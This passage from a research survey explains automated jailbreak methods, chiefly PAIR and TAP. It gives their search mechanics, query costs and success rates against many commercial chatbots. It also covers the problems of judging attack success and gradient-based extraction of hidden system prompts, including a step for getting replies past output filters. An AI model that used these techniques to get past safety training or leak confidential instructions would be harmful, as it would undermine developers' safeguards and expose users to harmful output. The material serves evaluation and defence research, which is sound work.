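| C asks for a description of the object and then its name | Pass | A portable light with a handle, but no name | 6 |
| D asks how word games became popular | Fail | Not sent | – |

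The round uses three queries instead of four. No reply scores 10, so the program keeps B and C and drops A. In the next round, the attacker model writes four prompts that follow from B and four that follow from C. When it works on C, its input includes the description of a portable light but not the reply to B.

A PAIR stream would have contained only one of these candidates. If that had been D, PAIR would have sent it to the chatbot, which would have answered with some history of word games. The exchange would then have been added to the attacker model's conversation and used up one of the stream's three steps.

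### How many queries TAP can use

With the settings in the paper, the first round can send at most 4 prompts. All four fit within the width of 10, so the second round can send 16. Ten of those survive, and each of the remaining eight rounds can send 40:

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340

Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser limit of 400 prompts, which is b × w × d. Against GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading commercial model at the time of the main experiments, the search sent an average of only 22.5 prompts per request. It can send 20 in the first two rounds alone, so only a few searches can have come close to the limit.

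These figures count only messages to the target. Every candidate prompt also requires a call to the attacker model and another for the topic check, and every reply needs a score. TAP therefore shifts some of the work to models that the attacker chooses and controls, which suits an attacker who worries about rate limits or detection by the target's operator. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the total cost was under $3 per request on each commercial target that the team priced.

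### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on the 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both. Unlike Chao and colleagues, they averaged the number of queries over failures as well as successes. They also judged the final replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The last two columns give success according to these human judgments.

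| Target | TAP | TAP queries | PAIR | PAIR queries | TAP, human verdict | PAIR, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | 88% | 62% |
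| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | 42% | 22% |

TAP succeeded more often on every target and used fewer queries on most. Human judges also ranked TAP higher, but often by a smaller margin. On GPT-4-Turbo, the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 18. GPT-4 judged somewhat leniently, and the team measured its false-positive rate at 13%.

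PAIR may also have had a lower query limit than TAP. It averaged exactly 60.0 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which suggests a limit of 60 queries per request. TAP averaged nearly twice that on Claude 3 Opus, so some of its advantage there may come from continuing after PAIR had to stop. A higher limit can't explain the results on GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o, where TAP needed fewer than half as many queries as PAIR.

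After finishing its other experiments, the team built a new set of 123 requests so that it could not have tuned TAP to them. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 85% of these requests and PAIR on 52%. Both teams also tested targets protected by add-on defences, which often reduced success but did not reliably stop either method.

### What branching and pruning contribute

To separate the effects of branching and the topic check, Mehrotra and colleagues attacked GPT-4-Turbo with two reduced versions of TAP. One wrote a single revision per round, and the other kept the branching but skipped the topic check. The comparison also includes PAIR, which has neither feature.

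| Version | Branching | Topic check | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | No | No | 44% | 47.1 |
| TAP without branching | No | Yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| TAP without pruning | Yes | No | 72% | 55.4 |
| Full TAP | Yes | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |

A single chain uses far fewer queries than a tree, so the team ran the version without branching 40 separate times on each request and counted a success if any run worked. It still succeeded on only 48% of requests.

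Branching accounts for most of the gain in success rate. Adding it to PAIR raises the rate by 28 points, while adding the topic check alone raises it by four points, or two requests out of 50. Adding the topic check to the branching search raises the rate by another 12 points and cuts the average number of queries by more than half.

Deleting off-topic prompts saves queries because the program never sends them. It also leads to more successes, partly because off-topic prompts would otherwise compete with useful ones for the ten places in the tree. In the word game, the chatbot would readily answer candidate D. If the evaluator scored that answer even slightly higher than a refusal, D could push out a request for the word. When a round produces more than ten off-topic prompts, they can fill every place, leaving the search with no prompts about its goal.

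The other reason is that an off-topic prompt stays in the attacker model's conversation and affects what it writes next. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that one off-topic prompt made the next up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too, even though the conversation showed that the first had failed. They also report that most of the prompts PAIR's attacker model wrote were off-topic.

Choosing nodes by their scores seems to have mattered much less. In another test on GPT-4-Turbo, the evaluator scored prompts only 0 or 1, so all failed prompts tied and the program had to choose arbitrarily among them when cutting the tree to ten. Success was 86%, one request more than with the ten-point scale, and the average number of queries hardly changed. The benefit on this target therefore came from trying several revisions and staying on topic, and there is little sign that the evaluator's scores distinguished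 near misses from hopeless failures.

With a shorter version of the attacker model's instructions that left out the detailed examples, the attack still succeeded on 82% of requests, although it needed an average of 35 queries.

TAP depends heavily on an evaluator that recognises success correctly. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, its success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator often accepted replies that did not fulfil the request, which ended the search after an average of 4.4 queries. A simple check for refusal phrases did just as badly. A version of TAP that used Llama Guard as the evaluator and also lacked the topic check succeeded 26% of the time.

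Wrongly accepting a failed reply does more damage in a search than in a single test, because the judge scores many replies. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of the first 20 failures (1 − 0.95²⁰) and ending the search by mistake.

### Transfer compared with GCG

PAIR and TAP can search directly on a closed model, but transfer still matters to an attacker who would rather search on a cheap or unmonitored one. Mehrotra and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on other targets:

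| New target | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 of 49 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11 of 49 | 8 of 47 | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-4 | 7 of 49 | 8 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 of 49 | 11 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 49 | 10 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| PaLM 2 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 47 | 8 of 50 |
| Gemini Pro | 27 of 49 | 16 of 47 | 2 of 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 49 | 2 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

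The readable prompts generally transferred better, though PaLM 2 was a partial exception. All the figures may be somewhat high, because the team ran its judge ten times on each case and counted a success if any verdict was yes.

Chao and colleagues had found a similar pattern for PAIR. Of its prompts for Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% of GCG's on each. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, where 57% of its prompts worked, compared with 52% of PAIR's. Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's general advantage to the meaning of its prompts. Different models learn from similar text, so an argument that works on one may well work on another.

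The two papers report very different success rates for GCG against GPT-3.5, 57% in one and 8% in the other. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's updates had made its models more resistant. But they tested a version from June 2023, and Chao and colleagues tested one from that November, so updates alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The teams also used different requests and judges.

The target model used in the search also affects transfer. TAP's prompts for GPT-4-Turbo worked on GPT-4o in 34 of 42 cases, about twice the rate of its prompts for Vicuna. A prompt that gets past a well-defended model may be more likely to work elsewhere, and it may also help that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer. PAIR's prompts for GPT-4-Turbo worked on GPT-4 more often than TAP's did, in 18 of 22 cases against 24 of 42. But PAIR had succeeded on only about half as many requests.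 Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that these were the ones that most models have difficulty refusing, which would raise PAIR's transfer rate even though its search was weaker.

### Baselines in 2026

The models targeted in both papers are obsolete, so the success rates of 88% on Vicuna and 84% on GPT-4-Turbo don't measure how vulnerable any current model is. Researchers still use PAIR and TAP as standard baselines that a new attack has to beat. Both methods work with any pair of models that accept text, and the teams published their code. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, runs the official versions of both. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) lists later methods that build on the same setup by giving the attacker model more time to reason or training it for the task.

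Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, ran both baselines on 100 AdvBench requests with Mixtral as the attacker model, and counted only the first ten queries of each search:

| Target | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 2% |

These are smaller, cheaper models, so the results are weak evidence of how the developers' flagship models would perform. Ten queries are also very few for either method. They cover TAP's first round and part of its second, but not even one prompt from each of PAIR's usual 30 streams. An old attacker model limited to ten queries can still succeed against some recent products, though Claude Haiku 5.5 refused far more consistently than the other two.

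Researchers have also applied TAP to prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used TAP to represent black-box search and GCG to represent gradient search. The targets were agents, language models that can use tools such as email, and an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action. A program checked this from the state of the simulated environment, which avoids the errors of a judge model. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only about 5%, and attacks developed on the smaller open models did not transfer.

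Hofer and colleagues also found that stronger attacker models wrote more effective injections, unless their safety training made them refuse the task. This fits with GPT-3.5's poor performance as PAIR's attacker model. A developer who wants to test a product this way may therefore need a capable attacker model that doesn't refuse to write attacks.

PAIR outperforms TAP in some tests. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark organised around categories of US crime, reports that PAIR produced highly harmful replies from both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. TAP had a moderate effect on Llama and left Gemma's scores close to their baseline in most categories. In the ten-query test by Tan and colleagues, TAP led PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B by only 69% to 66% on the AdvBench requests. PAIR scored higher on that model, 0.709 to 0.645, under a second evaluator, StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a reply is to someone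 making the harmful request. PAIR also scored slightly higher under StrongREJECT on Claude Haiku 5.5, although TAP had 15 successes to PAIR's two under the other evaluator.

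## Measuring success, 2024 to 2026

Changing who judges the replies can change which of two attacks looks stronger, as it did when Tan and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of requests, the number of tries and the length of the replies also affect the attack success rate, sometimes more than the choice of attack does.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual rate for n goals, with at most K replies per goal, as

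ASR = (1/n) × Σ 1[Judge(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is goal i and yᵢₜ is the target's reply on try t. The term in brackets is 1 if the judge accepts any of the replies and 0 otherwise. Researchers' choices of goals, judge, K and the target's settings differ between papers.

### Why published rates rarely compare

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks. When attacks were scored by searching replies for refusal phrases, changing only the maximum number of tokens in the target model's reply changed success rates by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply gives a refusal more room to appear. Both PAIR and TAP cut replies off at 150 tokens.

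The goals differ in quality as well as in number. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests all ask how to make a bomb. Other collections contain questions that no model could answer, such as whether the user's symptoms mean cancer when no symptoms are given. Some requests are not really forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from another team's benchmark, including one that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten in the political activities category.

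The number of tries allowed per request can greatly affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that reported 89% success on Llama-2-13B-Chat for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. GCG got only one reply, after 500 steps of search. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its search.

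Pooling results across several attackers and targets has a similar effect. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) set four attacker models against nine targets in ten-turn conversations. They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of their 70 requests received the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings. The rates for individual targets ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers decline to compare their success rate with other studies because definitions of a jailbreak vary.

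### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench standardises the requests, the reply length and the judges. Its 510 harmful behaviours include 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a supporting passage and 110 with an image. The last two groups ask for help with specific situations, which a search engine would rarely provide. Researchers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test. The target model may write up to 512 tokens, which is enough for the scores to stabilise.

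Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on replies that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs chosen at random, and replies to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers failed on these cases. For copyrighted text, HarmBench compares the reply with the original using hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of passages, so it does not rely on a model to classify the reply.

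HarmBench's success rate is the share of test prompts that work. If an attack produces several prompts per goal, this rate is lower than the share of goals with at least one working prompt. HarmBench's first comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) emphasises reproducibility. Its maintainers archive the prompts that each attack found so that others can test them later, and they rank attacks and defences on a public leaderboard. They accept every kind of attack, including adaptive ones, and score them all with the same metrics. The whole procedure can run on cloud models, so a team without its own graphics processors can take part. A defence that blocks the archived prompts may still fail against a new search.

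### Compliance and usefulness

Souly and colleagues at Berkeley built StrongREJECT after trying to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack's inventors had reported 43% success against GPT-4, but when Souly's team read the full replies, most were too empty or incoherent to be helpful, even though the model had not refused.

StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories that all the major developers prohibit. Each has an answer that a tester can check, and a person with internet access could write a good one within an hour. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

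score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose the library's reading assistant narrows the murderer down to the household staff. A judge might rate this reply 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness. Those ratings rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, giving a score of 0.5. A flat refusal scores 0, and a reply that names the murderer and cites the chapter scores 1. A check for refusal phrases would count the partial answer and the full answer as equal successes.

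To compare judges, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models and treated the median rating as correct. The next table gives each judge's average signed and absolute errors on the 0-to-1 scale. It also gives the correlation between the judge's ranking of 17 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Bias | Absolute error | Rank correlation |
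|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's scoring instructions | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Checking replies for refusal phrases made attacks seem far more harmful than people judged them to be, and tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones. PAIR's scoring instructions, which TAP also uses, did better but still overrated replies. TAP counts only a top score as success, which should remove some of the overrating.

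Souly and colleagues then asked why so many compliant replies were useless. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse requests. Because Dolphin already answers forbidden requests, any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. They also tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals on safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. PAIR was one of the exceptions, scoring well on both compliance and usefulness.

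StrongREJECT does not fully measure harm, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that instructions may look good and still not work, but that correctness matters less for harassment, where the text itself does the damage. The published accuracy figures apply to only one judge model, so a researcher who gives the same grading instructions to a different model has to check the accuracy again.

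### Six judges against three people

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges for PAIR on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. Three expert annotators labelled each pair, agreeing 95% of the time, and the team compared each judge's labels with the majority label. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge accepts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
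|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Refusal phrases (from GCG) | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard to identify jailbreaks because their priority was to avoid counting harmless replies as jailbreaks, although GPT-4's judgments matched people's more often. Llama Guard is also open, so others can repeat the test. The researchers describe its false-positive rate as the lowest. The BERT classifier's rate was lower, but it missed three in four jailbreaks.

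The sample was small. The percentages are consistent with 57 harmless replies and 43 jailbreaks, which would mean that GPT-4 wrongly accepted nine replies and Llama Guard four. A difference of five replies is weak evidence for choosing between the two judges.

The choice still has a large effect on the result. If α is the true share of successful replies, TPR the share of those that the judge accepts and FPR its false-positive rate, the expected measured rate for single replies is

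TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If half the replies are real jailbreaks, Llama Guard would label 30% of them as jailbreaks (0.53 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.5) and GPT-4 would label 54.5%. The true share, α, can be calculated from a judge's result if its false positive and false negative rates are known and hold for the replies being judged.

A judge's errors often vary with the target model and the attack, which can distort comparisons of success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. For one model, it counts 90% of the real jailbreaks and 30% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. For the other, it counts 76% and 16%. The measured rates are then 60% and 46%, so the first model wrongly looks less safe. They also cite earlier research in which two judges often mistook a safe habit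 of Claude 2.1's for harmful behaviour, an error the judges rarely made with other models.

TAP's results show how much a human check can change a comparison between methods. Mehrotra and colleagues labelled replies without knowing which method had produced them. Averaged over the nine targets, TAP's success rate was 78% when judged by GPT-4 and 66% when judged by humans, while PAIR's was 58% and 53%. TAP's average lead therefore shrank from 20 points to 13. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, the human judges credited PAIR with more successes than GPT-4 did, so the automatic judge undercounted successes in some cases and overcounted them in others.

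### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Even with better models, the measured success rate still depends on the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 AdvBench requests each, and scored the results in three ways. Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% when they looked for refusal phrases, 20.0% when they used a trained classifier, and 26.8% when they gave StrongREJECT's instructions to Qwen3-30B, an open model.

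The gap between scoring methods was widest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by refusal phrases (96.0%) and last when scored by Qwen3 (2.7%). Its score by the classifier was 62.7%. The team read the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

The classifier and Qwen3 disagreed in the other direction on DeepInception, an attack built on a fixed fictional template. The classifier found no successes, while Qwen3 accepted 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so they could not tell which was right. Qwen3 also gave its highest average score, 52.7%, to an attack whose prompts it had written, while the classifier gave that attack 6.7%. The high score may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to keep the final judge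 separate from the models used in the search.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and agreement between them doesn't show that they are right. Hagendorff and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 rate every reply for harm from 0 to 5. The intraclass correlation, which gives credit for close ratings, averaged 0.883. Cohen's kappa, which in its usual form counts only exact matches and corrects for chance, averaged 0.516. The judges therefore mostly agreed about which replies were worse but were less consistent about the exact score, which matters because a success in this study required a score of 5.

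Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) calibrated a group of judge models against human labels in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They found that the models tended to label safe replies as unsafe, and that the human labelers agreed with one another more than they had expected. They left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because their judges could not assess it properly.

### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

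TAP's weaker evaluators ended searches early by accepting failed replies, and even a far more accurate judge can spoil a long search. Suppose every reply is harmless and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of them, independently each time. With 90 tries per goal, PAIR's usual limit, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The search would report success on about 60% of goals without finding any jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 tries and get 39.5%.

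False negatives do less damage than false positives in a search. Llama Guard misses 47% of jailbreaks, but if the search finds three jailbreaks for the same goal and the errors are independent, Llama Guard misses all three only about 10% of the time. The main effect is that the search needs more queries. This supports Chao and colleagues' decision to prioritize a low false-positive rate.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same kinds of reply tend to confuse a judge each time. In each row below, the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies on average:

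| Where the errors fall | Goals with a false success after 90 tries |
|---|---|
| Evenly and independently over all goals | 60% |
| On a tenth of goals, where the judge errs 10% of the time | 10% |
| On 1% of goals, where it always errs | 1% |

PAIR's results suggest that the judge's errors cluster. All 100 of its searches against Claude 2.1 failed, so Llama Guard must have rejected all of the roughly 9,000 replies. With an independent 7% chance of misjudging each one, it would have wrongly counted about 630 as successes. Most of the replies were presumably plain refusals, which a judge recognises easily, while the 100 items used to test the judge included harder cases.

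Clustering makes false successes rarer if the search cannot find the replies that confuse the judge. But a search uses its scores to choose later prompts, so it can learn to produce those replies. In the library example, the judge checks for the murderer's name, so a list of the novel's characters would pass. An attacker model that once asked for such a list would succeed at once, and could repeat the request for every other novel. The false-success rate could then approach 100%, however rarely the judge errs on ordinary replies. Mazeika and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming, and found that several earlier papers had reported success on the same measure their attacks optimised.

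A second judge that checks the final reply can remove most of the first judge's false successes. If the first judge produces false successes on 60% of goals and the second independently accepts 1% of those, false successes remain on only 0.6% of goals. Nearly all of them remain if both judges make the same mistakes. Two models with similar training may well do this, so human readers or a check against known facts are safer.

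### Repeating an unchanged request

Some of the success credited to jailbreak prompts comes from trying many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and drew 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the model's word choices highly random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%.

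The studies in this comparison used different judges, and the 160 requests were the same ones that Chouldechova and colleagues had criticised for including harmless questions. The 83% is therefore little evidence of how easily the model gives dangerous help, but it does show that an attack with 50 tries should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

A related experiment varied the temperature and other sampling settings on a different set of 100 requests. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature because the chances of success were spread over more requests. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% whether an attacker tries once or 49 times. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, one try still gives 20%, but 49 tries succeed on practically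 all requests.

Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent each of their 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judges had found a success. With 100 replies, the search for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and Qwen3 for 50%. One team member read the replies and estimated 42%, using personal judgement rather than written criteria. Some replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

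Even at 42%, a single refusal from this old model did not reliably predict what it would write on later tries. Chao et al., Mehrotra et al. and Mazeika et al. all turned off random sampling in their target models where possible. Such tests don't measure the extra chances an attacker gets when a product samples more randomly.

A baseline can also show whether an attack increased unsafe replies at all. Maple and colleagues sent 264 requests to eight open models, first unchanged and then rewritten with eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that they call the *resilience gap*. The average gap was about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. HarmBench, in contrast, found that size made no difference, but eight models are too few to decide the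 question.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judges may have made errors. Unlike JailbreakBench, MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private and lets only approved auditors and researchers see the evidence. This limits misuse but makes independent checks harder.

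### What a comparable report must state

To interpret an attack's success rate, a reader needs the exact list of goals, the definition of success and the target model's settings, including its system prompt, temperature and reply length. Even with these, a single percentage leaves out the resources the attack used and how certain the result is.

Measures of **resources used per success** should include failed searches. On GPT-4-Turbo, dividing the average number of queries by the success rate as judged by GPT-4 gives 27 queries per success for TAP and 107 for PAIR, a fourfold difference. Using human judges' success rates gives 30 and 81, less than a threefold difference. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for separate counts of attacker model calls, judge calls and gradient computations, since two attacks with the same number of queries can require very different amounts of computing.

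**The full budget curve** shows the success rate after one query, ten queries and so on up to the limit, alongside the same curve for the unchanged request. A result at one budget can mislead readers even about which attack is better. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate on Vicuna for an attack that rewrites prompts, using five parallel searches of up to five rounds, and 32% for DeepInception with a single reply. When they gave DeepInception five replies and the rewriting attack one search of five rounds, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had four fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

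Confidence intervals show how much a success rate could vary with a different sample of goals. TAP succeeded on 42 of 50 goals against GPT-4-Turbo, a rate of 84%, for which a standard 95% interval is about 71% to 92%. Hagendorff and colleagues give an interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, where two of 70 requests succeeded. These intervals don't account for bias in the judge or random variation between runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole search, because 100 replies drawn within one search still come from a single run.

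Human reviewers should check the replies that the search selected, because an automated judge that does well on a random sample may do worse on replies chosen for their high scores. They should not know which attack or model produced a reply, and they should also see some rejected replies to find successes that the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates reported separately for each target and each attack.

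Few studies meet all of these requirements. Nguyen and colleagues, who set out many of them, ran their own experiments only once and did not validate their Qwen3 judge against human labels.

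## Search for hidden system prompts, 2022 to 2026

A search for a hidden system prompt can reward partial success, because a reply that reveals half of the instructions is better than one that reveals none. But measuring how much of the prompt a reply reveals requires the original, which a real attacker does not have. When a method needs this measurement, the attacker therefore runs the search on other applications whose system prompts they know, then tries the resulting queries on the real target.

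*PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers kept the system prompt confidential for 3,945 (55%) of the 7,165 applications examined on Poe, a platform where people publish chatbots.

### How much of the text came back

*Exact match* requires the recovered text to equal the original, and *substring match* also allows extra text around it. Measures of *text overlap* give partial credit. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the score in its usual form is

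2L / (words in the original + words in the recovered text)

*Semantic similarity* is meant to compare the meanings of two texts. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Suppose the library's reading assistant has a one-line system prompt: "Never tell the reader who committed the murder." Three attempts to recover it might score as follows:

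| Recovered text | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the reader who committed the murder. | No | No | 0.88 |
| My instructions are: Never tell the reader who committed the murder. | No | Yes | 0.84 |
| Keep the killer's identity secret. | No | No | 0.15 |

ROUGE-L scores the first text highest, even though it means the opposite of the original. The third text has the same meaning as the original but shares almost none of its words.

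Similarity scores based on embeddings can also misjudge whether a prompt has been extracted. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for an agent that summarises a user's calendar. A version that told the agent to refuse each step scored 84.0 on ROUGE-L and 96.7 on BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. A correct paraphrase in a different format scored 27.3 and 86.5. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that embedding similarity can also be high when a model merely follows its instructions and reveals none of their text.

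The choice between exact and substring match can also change a result greatly. On one set of system prompts, Hui and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 succeeded 87% of the time by substring match and 33% by exact match, because many replies contained the whole prompt along with other text.

### Searching on applications the attacker controls

The earliest attacks used requests written by hand, without automated search. In 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro wrote requests and tested them on GPT-3. In 2023, Yiming Zhang and Daphne Ippolito collected requests from online sources and systematically measured how often they worked. Hui and colleagues later tried both sets on 50 Poe applications. Perez and Ribeiro's requests recovered 2% of the system prompts exactly, and Zhang and Ippolito's recovered 20%.

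A plain request works better on a model that follows instructions well. On one set of prompts about finance, Perez and Ribeiro's requests never succeeded against GPT-J, an open model from 2021, but recovered 37% of the prompts exactly from Vicuna, a model trained on users' conversations. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) reports similar results with newer models. One of its hand-written queries succeeded on 99% of a set of short prompts given to an undefended GPT-4, with success defined as a semantic similarity of at least 0.9 to the original prompt.

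Hui and colleagues' method, PLeak, replaces the hand-written request with one found by gradient search. The attacker sets up substitute applications from an open model and a handful of known system prompts, 16 by default. The search then looks for a single query P that makes the open model recite all of them. If s is one of the known prompts and s₁ to s_t are its first t tokens, the loss is

Loss(P, t) = −Σ (1/t) × log p(s₁, …, s_t | s, P)

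where the sum runs over the known prompts.

The search starts by optimizing the query to extract only the first t tokens of a prompt, where t is 30 or 50. When the loss stops falling, it raises t by the same amount and repeats the process until t covers the longest prompt. Hui and colleagues reason that the opening tokens matter most, because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue. Queries are 8 to 16 tokens long by default, and finding one takes about two hours on an A100 for a model with seven billion parameters.

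PLeak recovered 82% of prompts exactly on substitute applications when the search and the target used the same model, averaged over five models and five sets of prompts. In the Poe test, the queries had to transfer to unknown models, because Hui and colleagues found them on Llama 2 and did not know which models ran the applications. They chose applications with public system prompts so they could check the results.

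| Method | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro's requests | 2% | 16% |
| Zhang and Ippolito's requests | 20% | 24% |
| GCG with PLeak's goal | 8% | 10% |
| AutoDAN with PLeak's goal | 18% | 26% |
| PLeak, one query | 42% | 60% |
| PLeak, four queries | 68% | 72% |

PLeak's lead on Poe comes partly from its search and partly from an extra step meant to get replies past output filters. Hui and colleagues credit that step with about 50 points of the substring-match rate.

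Transfer between datasets was also uneven. For one pair, queries succeeded 99% of the time in one direction and 23% in the other. Hui and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the prompts, some of which contain only an instruction while others also include worked examples.

### A similarity reward

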